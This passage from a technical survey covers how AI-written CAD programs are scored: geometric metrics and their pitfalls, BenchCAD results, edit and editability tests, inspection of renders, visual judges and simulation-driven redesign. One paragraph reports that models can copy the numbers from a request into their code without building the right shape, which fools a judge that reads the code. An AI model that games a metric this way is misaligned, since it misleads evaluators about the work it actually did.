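**Size and position.** *BenchCAD* (Zhang and colleagues) moves each part's centre to the origin and divides its coordinates by half the length of its longest side. Wang and colleagues scale every part to a unit bounding box. *CADFit* (2026), another system for turning meshes into programs, searches for the position, rotation and overall scale that give the lowest Chamfer distance. After any of these adjustments, the plate whose centimetre dimensions were typed as millimetres scores a perfect 1. That score is fair if the model saw only pictures without a scale, but wrong if the request gave dimensions.

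Scaling can also make a fault look worse. A plate that is 88 mm long instead of 80 mm has an IoU of about 0.91 with the correct one. Scaling it uniformly to 80 mm makes it too narrow and too thin, and the IoU drops to about 0.83.

Kabisov and colleagues score each part at the size and position the program gave it, because a part built at a different size does not reproduce the input. Scoring this way lowered the mean IoU of an older model, cadrille, from 92.9% to 89.7% on a test set of simple parts and from 67.0% to 66.2% on real mechanical components.

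**Orientation.** Without rotation alignment, a perfect copy of the plate standing on its long edge scores an IoU of 0.08. Niu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *CME-CAD*, note that a wrong coordinate system can make IoU fail completely even when the shape is right. Their solution is to score the frame separately:

```
plane score = 1 − β × (distance between origins) − γ × (misalignment of axes)
```

The weights β and γ set how much each error counts. Counting the two errors separately seems better than ignoring one of them.

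A more common solution is to try all 24 ways of setting a cube down squarely (six faces, four quarter-turns each) and keep the best score. *BenchCAD* offers this as a diagnostic, and *ExpConCAD* (2026), a text-to-CAD system, applies it to both IoU and Chamfer distance:

```
rotation-invariant IoU = max over 24 rotations g of IoU(g·A, B)
```

As with position, ignoring orientation is safe only for a loose part. The 24 rotations also don't align a correct part with the reference if it is turned by 45 degrees.

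None of the 24 rotations turns a part into its mirror image. An alignment that also allowed reflections would accept a left-hand bracket in place of a right-hand one. Even without reflections, a mirrored bracket can score close to 1 if the only difference is which side one small hole is on. Kabisov and colleagues treated mirrored parts as duplicates when they assembled their test set. That makes sense for keeping the set varied, even though a workshop can't use a part in place of its mirror image.

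**Voxel size.** *BenchCAD* uses a grid of 64 × 64 × 64 voxels. On the 80 mm plate, each voxel is 1.25 mm wide, so a half-millimetre error in a hole's diameter is smaller than a voxel and may not change the score, depending on where the voxels fall. Suppose the grid is centred on the plate and a voxel counts as filled when its centre is inside the part. Every thickness between 3.75 and 6.25 mm then fills exactly four layers, so a plate 5 mm thick would get a perfect score against the 6 mm reference, although its true IoU is about 0.83. *CADDesigner* (2025), an agent for conceptual design, instead fixes the voxel width at 0.02 units, so its resolution relative to the part depends on the part's size in those units.

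**Number of points.** *TraceCAD* and *CADDesigner* sample 2,048 points per surface, while Wang and colleagues sample 30,000 and Chen, Lu and colleagues sample 50,000. Two random samples of the same surface contain different points, so even a perfect copy has a Chamfer distance above zero. With 2,048 points on the plate, the nearest point in the other sample is on average about 1 mm away, so a perfect copy has a Chamfer distance of about 2 mm. Omitting all four holes from the copy adds less than 0.1 mm.

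Kabisov and colleagues' results show the same effect. On the test set of simple parts, their best model's median Chamfer distance fell from 0.15 to 0.042 when they increased the number of points from about 8,000 to 30,000. If the distances are squared, closer spacing alone would produce almost exactly that drop, so most of the 0.15 was probably sampling noise.

A program that crashes produces no shape to compare, so evaluators must either score it as zero or leave it out of the average. Wang and colleagues advise reading IoU and Chamfer distance together with the share of invalid programs, because a model can score well by finishing only the easy parts. IoU is also undefined when the reference mesh has gaps. On the real mechanical components, Kabisov and colleagues raised cadrille's mean IoU from the published 47.6% to 67.0% just by averaging over the parts where the generated and reference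 shapes were both proper solids. This 19.4-point increase is larger than many of the differences between competing models.

### BenchCAD

*BenchCAD* applies these metrics to the largest set of industrial parts described here. Its 17,900 programs fall into 106 families, such as gears, springs, flanges and twist drills. Experts wrote a generator for each family, and 52 families take their dimensions from published engineering standards. Each family has easy, medium and hard versions. Zhang and colleagues set two tasks that involve writing programs and two that involve answering questions about parts.

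In the task called Vision2Code, the model sees four views of a part and writes a program for it. The main score is voxel IoU. The results also include Chamfer distance, the share of programs that ran, and the share of the part's essential operations that the program used, such as a sweep for a spring. A selection of the results at publication in May 2026:

| Model | Programs that ran | Voxel IoU | Chamfer distance | Essential operations | Total |
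|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (thinking) | 79.8% | 0.279 | 0.025 | 0.567 | 0.397 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.0% | 0.274 | 0.021 | 0.477 | 0.383 |
| GPT-5.3 (thinking) | 67.5% | 0.207 | 0.057 | 0.455 | 0.212 |
| OpenAI o3 | 5.6% | 0.500 | 0.014 | 0.444 | 0.108 |
| CADEvolve v3 (CAD specialist) | 92.7% | 0.750 | 0.008 | 0.372 | 0.601 |
| Cadrille-RL (CAD specialist) | 91.2% | 0.068 | 0.351 | 0.312 | 0.338 |

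The IoU of 0.500 for o3 comes from the one program in eighteen that ran, which shows why averaging matters. CADEvolve matched the shapes far better than the general models but used fewer of the essential operations. The totals are somewhat uncertain because Gemini's is 0.318 in the paper's text but 0.397 in its results table.

These scores are already out of date. Kabisov and colleagues cite a score of 0.706 that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6 Sol, working without tools on a subset of 1,000 parts. Their own system scored 0.910, but it received the target mesh instead of pictures and used that mesh to choose its final answer.

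Some of the low scores come from correct shapes in the wrong orientation. Zhang and colleagues took 164 parts made by GPT-4o and compared each part's IoU without rotation to its best IoU across 24 rotations. Rotation added 0.046 on average when the reference part was built up from the horizontal plane. It added an average of 0.231 for one vertical plane and 0.214 for the other, and 0.80 for one part. This is probably because most CAD programs start from the horizontal plane, so models do too. Taking the best of 24 scores never lowers the result and can raise it even for a wrong shape, so the gain on horizontal parts roughly indicates how much of the improvement is due to chance.

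Cadrille-RL's IoU of 0.068 may have a similar cause. It is close to the IoU of the perfect plate standing on its edge, and Kabisov and colleagues measured a mean IoU of 0.66 for cadrille on real mechanical components.

Other failures are errors in the shape itself:

- GPT-5.3 modelled a hexagonal bolt with the right body but no thread, and without the chamfer on its head.
- A twisted bracket came out as two brackets at right angles with no twisted piece between them. The program never used the twisting operation.
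- A coil spring came out as a uniform helix with the wrong cross-section. The German standard for such springs requires the coils to close up at each end and finish in a flat surface, so that the spring can stand and take a load.

A fault like the bolt's lowers IoU only slightly, because a thread is a thin layer on a thick rod. Zhang and colleagues wrote in a post about the benchmark that models get silhouettes roughly right but leave out threads and fillets.

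### Scoring a change to a part

In *BenchCAD*'s editing task, the model receives a working program and an instruction such as drilling a 6 mm hole. There are 748 of these tasks. Raw IoU would be almost useless here, because the unedited part already resembles the target. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure how much of the remaining gap the model closed:

```
edit score = ( IoU(G, T) − IoU(O, T) ) / ( 1 − IoU(O, T) )
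```

O is the original part, T the target and G the model's result. Scores below 0 count as 0, and the benchmark reports the average over all tasks.

Suppose the original is the plate without holes and the instruction is to drill them. Returning the plate unchanged gives an IoU of 0.975 but an edit score of 0. Drilling 4.5 mm holes gives an edit score of 0.81, and drilling only three of the four holes gives 0.75. Drilling all four holes 3 mm out of place gives 0, because the part is further from the target than the undrilled plate. The edit score is more sensitive to small features than IoU, but it still gives most of the credit to a plate that lacks a bolt hole.

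One task in the benchmark was to cut a hole of 20 mm radius right through a motor end cap. Three of the four models tested cut the hole in the flange before adding the boss (a raised cylinder) on top, so the boss sealed the hole. The result had an IoU of 0.961, but the unedited part already scored 0.941, so the edit score is only 0.34.

The best model at publication, GPT-5.3 with thinking, averaged 0.865. Zhang and colleagues still consider editing the models' weakest area, and the most important one because engineers mostly change existing parts. Singh and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Of 2,330 model-task pairings, 1,071 passed only when the model edited an existing part, and 231 only when it built the part from scratch. However, their results were much worse when an edit affected other features of the part. The two groups may therefore disagree because their benchmarks contain different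 kinds of edits.

### Equal shapes from unequal programs

A perfect shape score doesn't show how the program built the shape. Kabisov and colleagues point out that a cylinder made by extruding a many-sided polygon passes both IoU and Chamfer distance, and that, in the extreme case, a part built from tiny cubes does too. An engineer couldn't widen a hole in such a part by changing one number.

They propose a score that also compares the direction each surface faces. A point on one part matches a point on the other if the two are within a distance τ and their surface normals differ by at most an angle α. With g(α) as the F-score of these matches, the Generalized Match Score is the average of g over all angles up to 25 degrees, times 100:

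```
GMS = (100 / 25°) ∫ g(α) dα, from 0° to 25°
```

This penalizes the part made of cubes, because its stepped surface faces the wrong way almost everywhere it should be curved. But τ is 5% of the part's size, which is 4 mm on the plate. If all four holes are 3 mm out of place, every point on their walls still has a matching point on the reference 3 mm away that faces the same direction, so the plate would get a nearly perfect score.

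Another approach is to check which operations the program uses, as *BenchCAD* does. GPT-5.3 used an extrusion for 83% of the parts that called for one, but a chamfer for only 9%. These figures can mislead, because different operations can build the same solid. GPT-5.3 used the cylinder command in under 5% of the cases where the reference did, probably because it often extruded a circle instead, which is just as easy to edit.

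The most direct test of a program is to change its numbers and run it again. *MIRAGE-CAD* (2026) did this for 74 generated programs, changing each named parameter by 10% and 25% in both directions. The part stayed valid in 99.8% of the 1,608 trials, and its geometry changed in 82.2%. But on average the named parameters controlled only 29.3% of the numbers that set the part's geometry, and the rest were typed in directly.

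*CRAFT* (2026) shows why the success rate of such edits means little without the number of parameters. GPT-4o's programs passed 95% of the edit trials but exposed an average of 0.1 parameters each, so there was almost nothing to edit. GPT-5.2's programs exposed an average of 4.2, and the *CRAFT* system's exposed 13.1. *CRAFT* also measures the share of a program's secondary values that are formulas based on other parameters, such as the spacing of the plate's holes. This share was 66.8% for *CRAFT*, 47.7% for GPT-5.2 and 3.0% for GPT-4o.

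An edited program can still run without making the intended change. *ABRA-CAD* (2026), which reconstructs programs from finished geometry, therefore checks the result after altering a hole radius or an extrusion distance, and counts a program with no such dimension as a failure. Its two methods passed all the checks on 67.5% and 77.5% of programs, compared with 68.5% for the older CAD-Recode. Changing one number at a time can also miss faults that appear only when several change together. On the plate, 12 mm holes fit at the original 8 mm from the edge, and 5 mm holes fit at 3 mm, but 12 mm holes at 3 mm break through the side. To avoid such faults, *From Static Models to Editable CAD* (2026) aims for a valid part at every permitted combination of values.

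*A Design-Intent-Preserving Agent Harness for Parametric CAD Modeling* (2026) makes the same relative change to the generated part and the reference, then compares their shapes again. Checking how the part responds to a change is the right test, but the comparison still uses the old metrics, which can give a high score to a part with misplaced holes. If the test lengthens the plate with typed-in hole coordinates to 100 mm, the holes end up 10 mm out of place, but the IoU is still 0.96.

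## Inspecting rendered images

Most requests come without a reference solid to compare the part with, but a person or a model can still look at rendered images of it. Rendering takes seconds, and the images sometimes reveal faults that nobody thought to measure, such as a rib on the wrong side. How much they reveal depends on the cameras and the viewer. In tests from the first half of 2026, models learned far less from a part's renders than from its program. Models with tools for measuring images and checking their own work have since done much better.

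### Setting up the views

The usual camera positions are straight-on (front, top, right) and diagonal, where the camera faces a corner and shows three sides at once. Models tested on *BenchCAD* receive four diagonal views in a single image. Diagonal views make a part easy to recognise but can hide how deep a hole is. In an isometric view, where the camera tilts equally towards all three axes, the line of sight enters a 5 mm wide hole about 55 degrees from the hole's axis and hits the far wall 3.5 mm down. A hole right through the 6 mm example plate therefore looks the same as one that stops after 5 mm, even in views from four such cameras above the plate. A single view from below is enough to distinguish them, because it shows no openings if the holes stop short.

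More views don't always help a model much. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the four views with a single front view, the total score of the model they tested fell only from 0.240 to 0.215. The model may have made poor use of the other views, since a front view alone leaves out a great deal.

The viewer also has to know which camera produced each image. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that a typo in *BenchCAD*'s prompt swapped all four camera positions. Anthropic corrected the typo before running its own tests, but it may have caused some of the wrongly oriented parts in the benchmark's original results.

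An orthographic render projects the part along parallel lines, so a 5 mm hole covers the same number of pixels at any distance. A perspective render shrinks distant features, as a photograph does. If the camera is 200 mm from the plate's nearest holes, the holes 64 mm further away look 24% narrower, and a viewer might mistake them for smaller holes. Orthographic views are better for judging dimensions, but they make depth harder to see. Seen from directly above, a raised disc and a shallow round recess can both look like a plain circle.

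An image's resolution limits how small an error it can show. If the plate's 80 mm length spans 768 pixels, each pixel covers about 0.1 mm, and a hole that is 4.5 mm wide instead of 5 mm is nearly five pixels too narrow. If four views share an image 256 pixels wide, each pixel covers at least 0.6 mm, and the same 0.5 mm error is smaller than a pixel.

Raising the image resolution from 256 to 768 pixels improved only one of the two versions of GPT-5.3 that Zhang and colleagues tested. The mean IoU of the version without extended thinking rose from 0.117 to 0.142. The thinking version rose from 0.166 to 0.180 at 512 pixels, then fell to 0.117 at 768. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the finer detail misled its reasoning, but differences this small and irregular could also be noise.

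To show the inside of a part, a script can cut it open before rendering it:

```python
block = cq.Workplane("XY").box(200, 100, 100).translate((0, 62, 0))
half = plate.intersect(block)        # keeps the material beyond y = 12 mm
cq.exporters.export(half, "section.svg",
                    opt={"projectionDir": (0, -1, 0)})
```

A section view cuts the plate along a plane through two of its holes and shows the cut face. A through hole appears as a channel from top to bottom, and a blind hole as a notch. Someone has to choose the plane carefully, because a cut through the middle of the plate would miss all four holes.

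An overlay compares a part with a reference or an earlier version by drawing one semi-transparently on top of the other. For a difference image, a script renders both from the same camera and subtracts the pictures pixel by pixel. One missing hole changes the plate's volume by only 0.6%, but in a top view 768 pixels wide it leaves a bright disc of about 1,800 pixels on a black background. Difference images are especially useful after an edit because they also show unrequested changes.

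Both renders need the same scale. Many renderers zoom in until the part fills the frame, and *BenchCAD* scales its pictures this way too. This makes a plate built at a tenth of its proper size look identical to the correct one. It also makes a plate that is 2 mm too long differ from the correct one along almost every edge in the picture.

### Faults that renders hide

Some faults don't show in ordinary pictures, however good the viewer is:

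| Fault in the plate | Appearance in diagonal views from above | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed cavity inside | Invisible, from below as well | A section cut through the cavity, or the volume |
| Holes 5 mm deep | Same as through holes | A view from below |
| Holes 4.5 mm wide | A few pixels narrower at most | A difference image, or the radius in the kernel |
| Two halves that touch but aren't joined | One plate, perhaps with a line across it | The number of solids |
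| Unwanted boss on the underside | Hidden behind the plate | A view from below |

The touching halves have coincident faces, which are faces that occupy exactly the same place. Where coincident faces lie on the outside of a part, the renderer can draw only one of them, and the surface may flicker as the camera moves. A still picture can show one clean surface even though the file contains two bodies. Narrow gaps are almost as hard to see. CADSmith's judge passed the drone frame after receiving three renders of it, despite gaps between the arms and hub.

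For most rows of the table, a measurement from the kernel is cheaper and more certain than a better picture.

### CADCodeVerify

*Generating CAD Code with Vision-Language Models for 3D Designs* (Alrashedy, Tambwekar et al., 2025) presented CADCodeVerify, an early system that automates the viewer's job. One model designs, inspects and repairs the part.

The model first writes a CadQuery program, and rewrites it if it crashes. Software then renders the part from four angles, 90 degrees apart. The model writes two to five yes-or-no questions based only on the request. For the example plate, it might ask whether there are four holes and whether each is near a corner. It answers the questions from the renders, gives its reasoning, and can reply "unclear" if the renders don't show the answer. The system discards the questions answered "yes", and the model turns the rest into repair instructions.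 The model then rewrites the program, with the renders included in its input. Alrashedy and colleagues ran up to two rounds of this.

The camera angles alone can make such a system fail. If the four cameras circle a flat plate at its own height, the images show only its edges, and the model should answer "unclear" to any question about the holes.

To test the system, Alrashedy and colleagues built CADPrompt, a set of 200 objects with requests written by people and reference programs written by a CAD expert. The table gives the results for GPT-4 with a few worked examples in its prompt. The distances are medians, measured after aligning each part with its reference and scaling both to fit a unit cube.

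| Feedback to the model | Average surface distance | Hausdorff distance | Programs that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.155 | 0.494 | 96.0% |
| One render and a request to fix discrepancies (3D-Premise) | 0.137 | 0.446 | 91.0% |
| CADCodeVerify | 0.127 | 0.419 | 96.5% |
| Measured differences from the reference | 0.103 | 0.399 | 95.5% |

The paper's headline results are that CADCodeVerify reduced the distance by 7.3% and raised the share of running programs by 5.5 percentage points compared with 3D-Premise, an older method that made more programs crash. Compared with no feedback, CADCodeVerify reduced the distance by 18% but raised the share of running programs by only half a percentage point. Measurements against the reference worked better than pictures, but a new design has no reference.

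Further tests suggest that the renders helped more than the questions. On 100 of the prompts, the distance was 0.156 without feedback and 0.126 with the full system. When Alrashedy and colleagues withheld the renders from the repair step, it was 0.153, so written feedback alone barely reduced the distance.

A likely reason is that many of the answers were wrong. Alrashedy and colleagues checked the answers for 50 objects by hand and found 64.6% correct in the first round and 68.2% in the second. With three questions per part, all three first-round answers would be right for about 27% of parts if errors were independent. Feedback from a person who chose the best of the four views reduced the distance on 50 objects to 0.120, compared with 0.137 for CADCodeVerify.

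GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these figures are mainly of historical interest, but few later projects have checked a visual judge's individual answers by hand.

### Newer judges and human opinion

*P3D-Bench* uses Gemini 3.1 Pro as a judge in two ways. In the first, Gemini receives four renders of a part, without the program, and rates the part from 1 to 10. The ratings mentioned earlier, about 0.8 for resemblance and 0.35 for geometry, came from this method. In the second, Gemini answers multiple-choice questions about parts built from text. Four questions cover the general form, and eight more cover sizes, counts and positions if the request gives exact dimensions.

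For the multiple-choice questions, the judge receives both the program and the renders. Its prompt tells it to reason from the finished geometry, not the variables in the code, but the scores suggest that it sometimes relies on the code anyway. Questions about exact numbers should be harder than questions about general form. In three of the four formats, GPT-5.5's parts did score lower on exact numbers, averaging 0.84 compared with 0.90 on general form. In the fourth format, JSON, all nine general-purpose models scored higher on exact numbers.

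Yang and colleagues explain that a model can copy the numbers from a request into its own JSON without building the right shape, because they derived the requests from JSON files. Six of the nine models also scored higher on the numbers in OpenSCAD, another CAD language, so copying may not be limited to JSON. A judge that receives the program can evidently pass a part because the right numbers appear in the text.

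Yang and colleagues support the judge's scores with worked examples but don't report how often those scores agree with human ratings. The best evidence on agreement is still the experiment by Mallis and colleagues, where a visual judge scored 0.68 at telling acceptable parts from unacceptable ones (0.5 is chance). A judge with that score shouldn't accept or reject parts on its own, but it can still point out something worth measuring.

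Visual judges also disagree with simpler automatic scores. *CodeGen-3D* (Ji, Aditya and colleagues, 2026) had language models write scripts for Blender, a 3D modelling program, and rendered each result from six sides. When GPT-4o chose between pairs of results, it preferred some systems to others even when they had similar scores on CLIP, an older model that rates how well a picture matches a caption. Only human ratings could show whether GPT-4o detected faults that CLIP misses or had biases of its own.

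### Questions answered from images and from code

*BenchCAD* directly tests how much a model can learn from renders. Zhang and colleagues wrote 2,400 questions about its parts, such as how many teeth a gear has or how two diameters compare. Models answer each question once from four renders and once from the CadQuery program. Ratios must be within 5% of the correct value, and counts must be exact. A second author checked that the four views show enough to answer each question, so hidden features shouldn't explain wrong answers.

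Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest from images. The last column shows the benchmark's baseline, in which the pictures are blank.

| Type of question | From renders | From code | Blank pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the part and its features | 0.750 | 0.914 | 0.376 |
| Identifying the CAD operations | 0.462 | 0.782 | 0.325 |
| Working out the parameters | 0.536 | 0.867 | 0.418 |
| Spatial reasoning | 0.688 | 0.537 | 0.296 |
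| Total | 0.587 | 0.836 | 0.375 |

The same model with extended thinking had the best total from code, 0.838. Blank pictures still give a score of 0.375, presumably because some questions have only two possible answers and others have a typical value. The renders therefore added only about 0.21 to the score from guessing. On the parameter questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.426 with renders, almost the same as the baseline's 0.418.

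The comparison somewhat favours code because Zhang and colleagues took the correct answers from the programs' parameters, which the code often states outright. On spatial questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 did better with renders than with code, but GPT-5.3 did worse.

A program also lists operations without showing their combined result. In the end-cap task described earlier, the edited program contained a command to cut the hole, but a later command filled it. A reader could easily miss this in the code but would see it immediately in a render from the right side.

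A second experiment tested whether a picture can replace a written instruction. In the ordinary editing task, an instruction might be to increase a cylinder's radius from 4.5 to 5.85. Zhang and colleagues took 100 such tasks and gave four OpenAI models the original program and a render of the target, with no text. The models' overall edit scores fell to between 0.04 and 0.34. They could sometimes tell that a feature had appeared or disappeared, but they scored close to zero on changed dimensions and zero on complicated rebuilds.

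Zhang and colleagues attribute the near-zero edit scores to the fact that a render shows a part's shape but not its dimensions. That can't be the whole reason, because close values earn partial credit, and a model that changed the radius to 5.5 instead of 5.85 would still score about 0.72. The near-zero scores suggest that the models usually didn't find the dimension that had changed, or moved it the wrong way.

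Adding pictures of the original part to the written instruction made little difference for most of the models. OpenAI's o3 gained about 7 points, perhaps because the pictures clarified phrases such as "the longer end". The thinking version of GPT-5.3 lost about 20 points on the most complicated edits.

### Designers that inspect their own parts

The models in those experiments had to answer from the pictures as given. An agent with tools can enlarge a picture, count its pixels, build a part and compare the result with the target. In July 2026, Anthropic published *BenchCAD* scores for both conditions, on the task of writing a program from four renders:

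| Model | Voxel IoU without tools | Voxel IoU with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.277 | 0.521 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.378 | 0.678 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.366 | 0.821 |

Each score is an average of five runs on a random 1,000 of the 17,900 parts, with the models at their highest effort setting. In the runs with tools, the models had an image-cropping tool and a container (an isolated computing environment) with the image files and standard software libraries. Anthropic writes that the tools let the models check intermediate results visually, so they could evidently render a part before submitting it. Opus 5 scored higher with tools than with extended thinking alone, at the same or lower cost.

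Tools raised Opus 5's score by 0.455, but Anthropic didn't test them with rendering disabled, so nobody knows exactly how much of the gain came from the model looking at rendered images of its own part. The gain has at least three other possible sources.

Crash repair probably explains little. Claude Opus 4.7's programs ran in 94% of cases on this benchmark. If Opus 5's ran about as often, repairing every crash would add only about 0.02.

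Better reading of the target pictures probably explains more. Anthropic gave its models the same kinds of tools on Chartography, a test of reading specialised charts, and Opus 5's score rose from 29.6% to 83.0%. The model builds nothing in that test, so the whole gain came from its work on the pictures it was given. It can crop and measure a render in the same way, for example to find the size of a hole.

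Opus 5 gained much more from tools than Mythos 5 did on *BenchCAD*. Mythos 5 was slightly ahead without tools, but Opus 5 was ahead by 0.143 with them. Better reading doesn't explain this, because Mythos 5 was also slightly ahead on charts, both with and without tools. Most likely, Opus 5 was better at building a part, checking it and revising it. This process should easily catch a part in the wrong orientation. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, accepting any of 24 orientations raised a model's score from 0.240 to 0.308.

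The last possibility is that a script did some of the checking. Because the target views were files, the script could render a candidate from the same cameras, subtract those images from the targets, and adjust the dimensions to reduce the difference. The model wouldn't have to look at any images during that search.

Pictures without such tools have helped much less. Yang and colleagues gave two models a picture of the target part, their current program and renders of the part it produced, and let them revise the program for up to ten turns. GPT-5.5's average score rose from 0.720 to 0.722, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 0.715 to 0.745. GPT-5.5 stopped after the first turn in 62% of cases, while Gemini used all ten turns in 51%. Gemini's improvement may be smaller than it looks, because its geometry score rose by only 0.018 while the judge's score rose by 0.073, and the judge was also Gemini 3.1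 Pro.

In all these experiments, the model receives a picture of the correct part. A customer who describes a bracket in words usually has no such picture, so the model has to judge its renders against the text instead of subtracting one image from another. This may be why Mallis and colleagues found almost no benefit from adding renders to GPT-5.2's error messages.

Scores with tools have risen slightly since July. AnotherWrapper's *BenchCAD (With Tools)* (2026), a secondary leaderboard, listed Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 at 84.3% on 1 September.

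A high score without tools doesn't necessarily mean a model is good at reading renders in general. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model (2 billion parameters) on *BenchCAD*'s families of parts. It scored 0.752 from pictures alone, about twice what Opus 5 scored without tools. A model that has learned how the benchmark's flanges and springs are usually built can recognise the family and fill in much of the shape from memory. The benchmark's programs are public, so newer models may have learned from them too.

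## Simulating how the part behaves

Measurements and renders describe a part at rest. A simulation is needed to work out the forces that determine whether the example plate holds its load, or whether a latch springs back after someone closes a door. Finite element analysis computes how a part bends and how much stress it is under. Rigid-body simulation treats every part as perfectly stiff and computes how the parts of a mechanism move and push against each other.

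Someone has to choose the simulation's material, loads, friction and other inputs, and a wrong choice usually gives a believable wrong answer instead of an error message.

### Stress in the example plate

In a finite element analysis, the small elements that fill the part meet at shared points, called nodes. Each element behaves like a spring whose stiffness depends on its shape and material. Together, the elements give one system of equations:

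```
K u = f
```

Here f lists the forces on the nodes, u lists how far each node moves, and K is the stiffness of the whole part. The software solves for u, uses it to compute the strain in each element (how much the material stretches relative to its length), and then computes the stress from the strain. K stays constant only if the part bends very little and the material springs back fully. Otherwise the analysis is nonlinear, and the software must apply the load in small steps and solve the equations repeatedly.

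The plate is simple enough for textbook formulas. Suppose the bolts hold it rigidly at one pair of holes, and a force F of 50 N pushes at right angles to the plate at the other pair, a distance L of 64 mm away. The width b is 40 mm, the thickness t is 6 mm, and E is the stiffness of the material:

```
stress     = 6FL / (bt²)   = 6 × 50 × 64 / (40 × 6²) ≈ 13 MPa
deflection = 4FL³ / (Ebt³) ≈ 2 mm, for a plastic with E = 3,000 MPa
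```

PLA, a common printing plastic, typically breaks at around 50 MPa, so the plate seems to have a safety margin of nearly four. At a thickness of 3 mm, the stress rises to about 53 MPa and the plate would probably break. The formula also gives a deflection of 16 mm, too large to trust because the formula assumes slight bending.

A finite element run on the plate involves several choices:

| Choice | Sensible for the plate | Possible mistake | Effect of the mistake |
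|---|---|---|---|
| Material | PLA | Steel | Still 13 MPa, but a deflection of only 0.03 mm |
| Size of the load | 50 N | 50 kg, which is about 490 N | 131 MPa |
| Direction of the load | At right angles to the plate | Along its length | 0.2 MPa |
| Supports | One pair of holes held | Whole underside held | Almost no stress or deflection |
| Supports | One pair of holes held | Nothing held | The solver stops, because the plate can drift freely |
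| Contact | Bolt heads press on the plate | Hole walls glued to rigid pegs | Stress at the rims that rises with every finer mesh |
| Mesh size | Several elements through the thickness | One layer of simple elements | Too little deflection, and a result that changes with a finer mesh |

Missing supports are the only mistake that reliably stops the software. A wrong load direction is the easiest mistake to overlook, because the request doesn't give the direction. The 0.2 MPa result is correct if the plate lies flat against the wall and something hangs from it, but the stress is 64 times higher if the plate sticks out like a shelf.

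The stress formula also treats the plate as if it had no holes. The two fixed holes leave 30 mm of its 40 mm width, which raises the nominal stress there to about 18 MPa. Stress also concentrates at the rim of a hole. In a bent plate, the peak is about 1.8 to 3 times the stress without the hole, depending on the hole's width relative to the plate's thickness. For these holes the factor is about 2.3, so the peak is around 30 MPa, and pressure from the bolts may add to it. The safety margin is then less than two.

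### Testing a peak with a finer mesh

Finite element software can compute the stress at the edge of a hole, but coarse elements tend to average a sharp peak away. The usual check is to repeat the calculation with smaller elements. Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, give the example of a flat plate whose central hole had been reshaped by Tosca, an industrial shape optimizer, to lower the peak stress. The peak was 95.5 MPa with 16 elements along a quarter of the hole's edge, 109.4 MPa with 96, and 111.4 MPa with twice that number. The last refinement changed the result by under 2%, so the peak had nearly settled. The coarse mesh had missed a sharp step in the new outline, which made Tosca's design look 13% better than it was.

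Elastic theory predicts infinite stress at a perfectly sharp inner corner or at the edge of a rigid support, so the computed peak keeps rising as the mesh gets finer. An engineer can round the corner in the model, as it would be in the real part, or score the design on a less local measure than the single highest stress.

### Redesigning a stent from simulation results

In their main experiment, published in November 2026, Starostina and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve a magnesium stent, a tube of zigzag struts that a balloon expands to hold a blood vessel open. Expansion bends the struts most at their turns, called crowns, and magnesium alloys tear fairly easily. The researchers chose a less local score, the strain that only the worst tenth of the 60 crowns exceed. Moving the simulation's artificial supports changed the strain in the worst crown by 10% but the score by only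 1.4%. Within small tolerances, the new design had to open at least as wide as the original, use no more metal, and shorten no more during expansion.

The model had 15 simulations, including one of the original stent, and each took about two hours. It wrote a short file of up to about 1,650 dimensions, and a script built the stent, meshed it and ran the analysis, so the model never operated the simulation software itself. After each round of up to three designs, the model received a text summary with the score, the margin on every limit, and tables of the strain in each crown. The tables used the same crown names as the design file, so the model could easily find the dimensions that shape a crown where strain peaked. It could also analyse the results for every node and element with its own Python code and view its own plots.

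In the main run, the model lowered the score by 32%, and the language-model calls cost $19. Three quarters of that improvement came from the first three designs. Rebuilding and remeshing the same stent changes the score by up to about 2.5%, so the improvement is far larger than the noise.

The model could have produced much of this from general knowledge of mechanics, without the simulation results. To test whether it used the results, the researchers replayed part of the run with the strains swapped between crowns. The model then named 18 crowns across six designs as likely to be the most strained. Fourteen were among the five most strained in their design according to the false results, and only one was among the five that were actually most strained. With the true results, 12 of 18 were correct. The experiment had only two repeats of each version, but the outcome is hard to explain if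 the model was ignoring the simulation results.

The study also includes two smaller problems, the flat plate with a hole and a simplified single crown. The table shows how far each method lowered the peak stress or strain score within 13 to 15 simulations.

| Problem | Dimensions to choose | Analysis | Language models | Bayesian optimization | Tosca |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stent | About 1,650 | Nonlinear, 3D | 32% | Not run | 10% |
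| Plate with a hole | Up to 26 | Linear, 2D | 27–47% | 27%, with two dimensions | 36% |
| Single crown | 4 | Nonlinear, 2D | 10–22% in complete sessions | 9–15% | Not run |

Bayesian optimization, a standard method for expensive experiments, fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next trial. It was competitive on the crown, where there were fewer dimensions than simulations. On the plate, nine of twelve runs by four language models beat Tosca. The crown figures somewhat overstate the language models' performance, because ten sessions that ended early, mostly at their spending limits, improved the design by 6% at most.

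Tosca's result on the stent shows how a simplified material model can mislead an optimizer. The material data end at a strain of 0.18, and the simulation holds the stress constant beyond that. Tosca reduced its target, the peak stress on the surfaces it could move, by 39%, but strain built up in the small patches it could not move and reached 0.47 in one element. When Tosca started from GPT-6 Astra's first rough redesign instead, the combined improvement was 20%. Starostina and colleagues accept that an expert using different Tosca settings might do much better from the original design.

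Only one language model worked on the stent, and it did so twice. (An earlier series of runs, used to develop the system, reached 26%.) The original stent was also a published research design, which probably left more room for improvement than a commercial one would.

### Simulating mechanisms

A stent is a single part, but a latch or a clock has several, and the more common problem there is that they don't move as they should. Rigid-body simulation can test this much faster than a finite element model of the whole assembly. At each small time step, the software adds up the forces on every part from gravity, springs, motors and contact with other parts, updates the part's speed, moves it, and checks for new contacts.

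| Choice | Possible mistake | Effect of the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Joints | A hinge in the simulation where the CAD model has no pin | The door swings in the simulation but would fall off in reality |
| Contact shapes | A simplified outline that fills in the opening of a hook | Nothing can enter the hook |
| Friction | Too high or too low | A wedge holds when it should slip, or the reverse |
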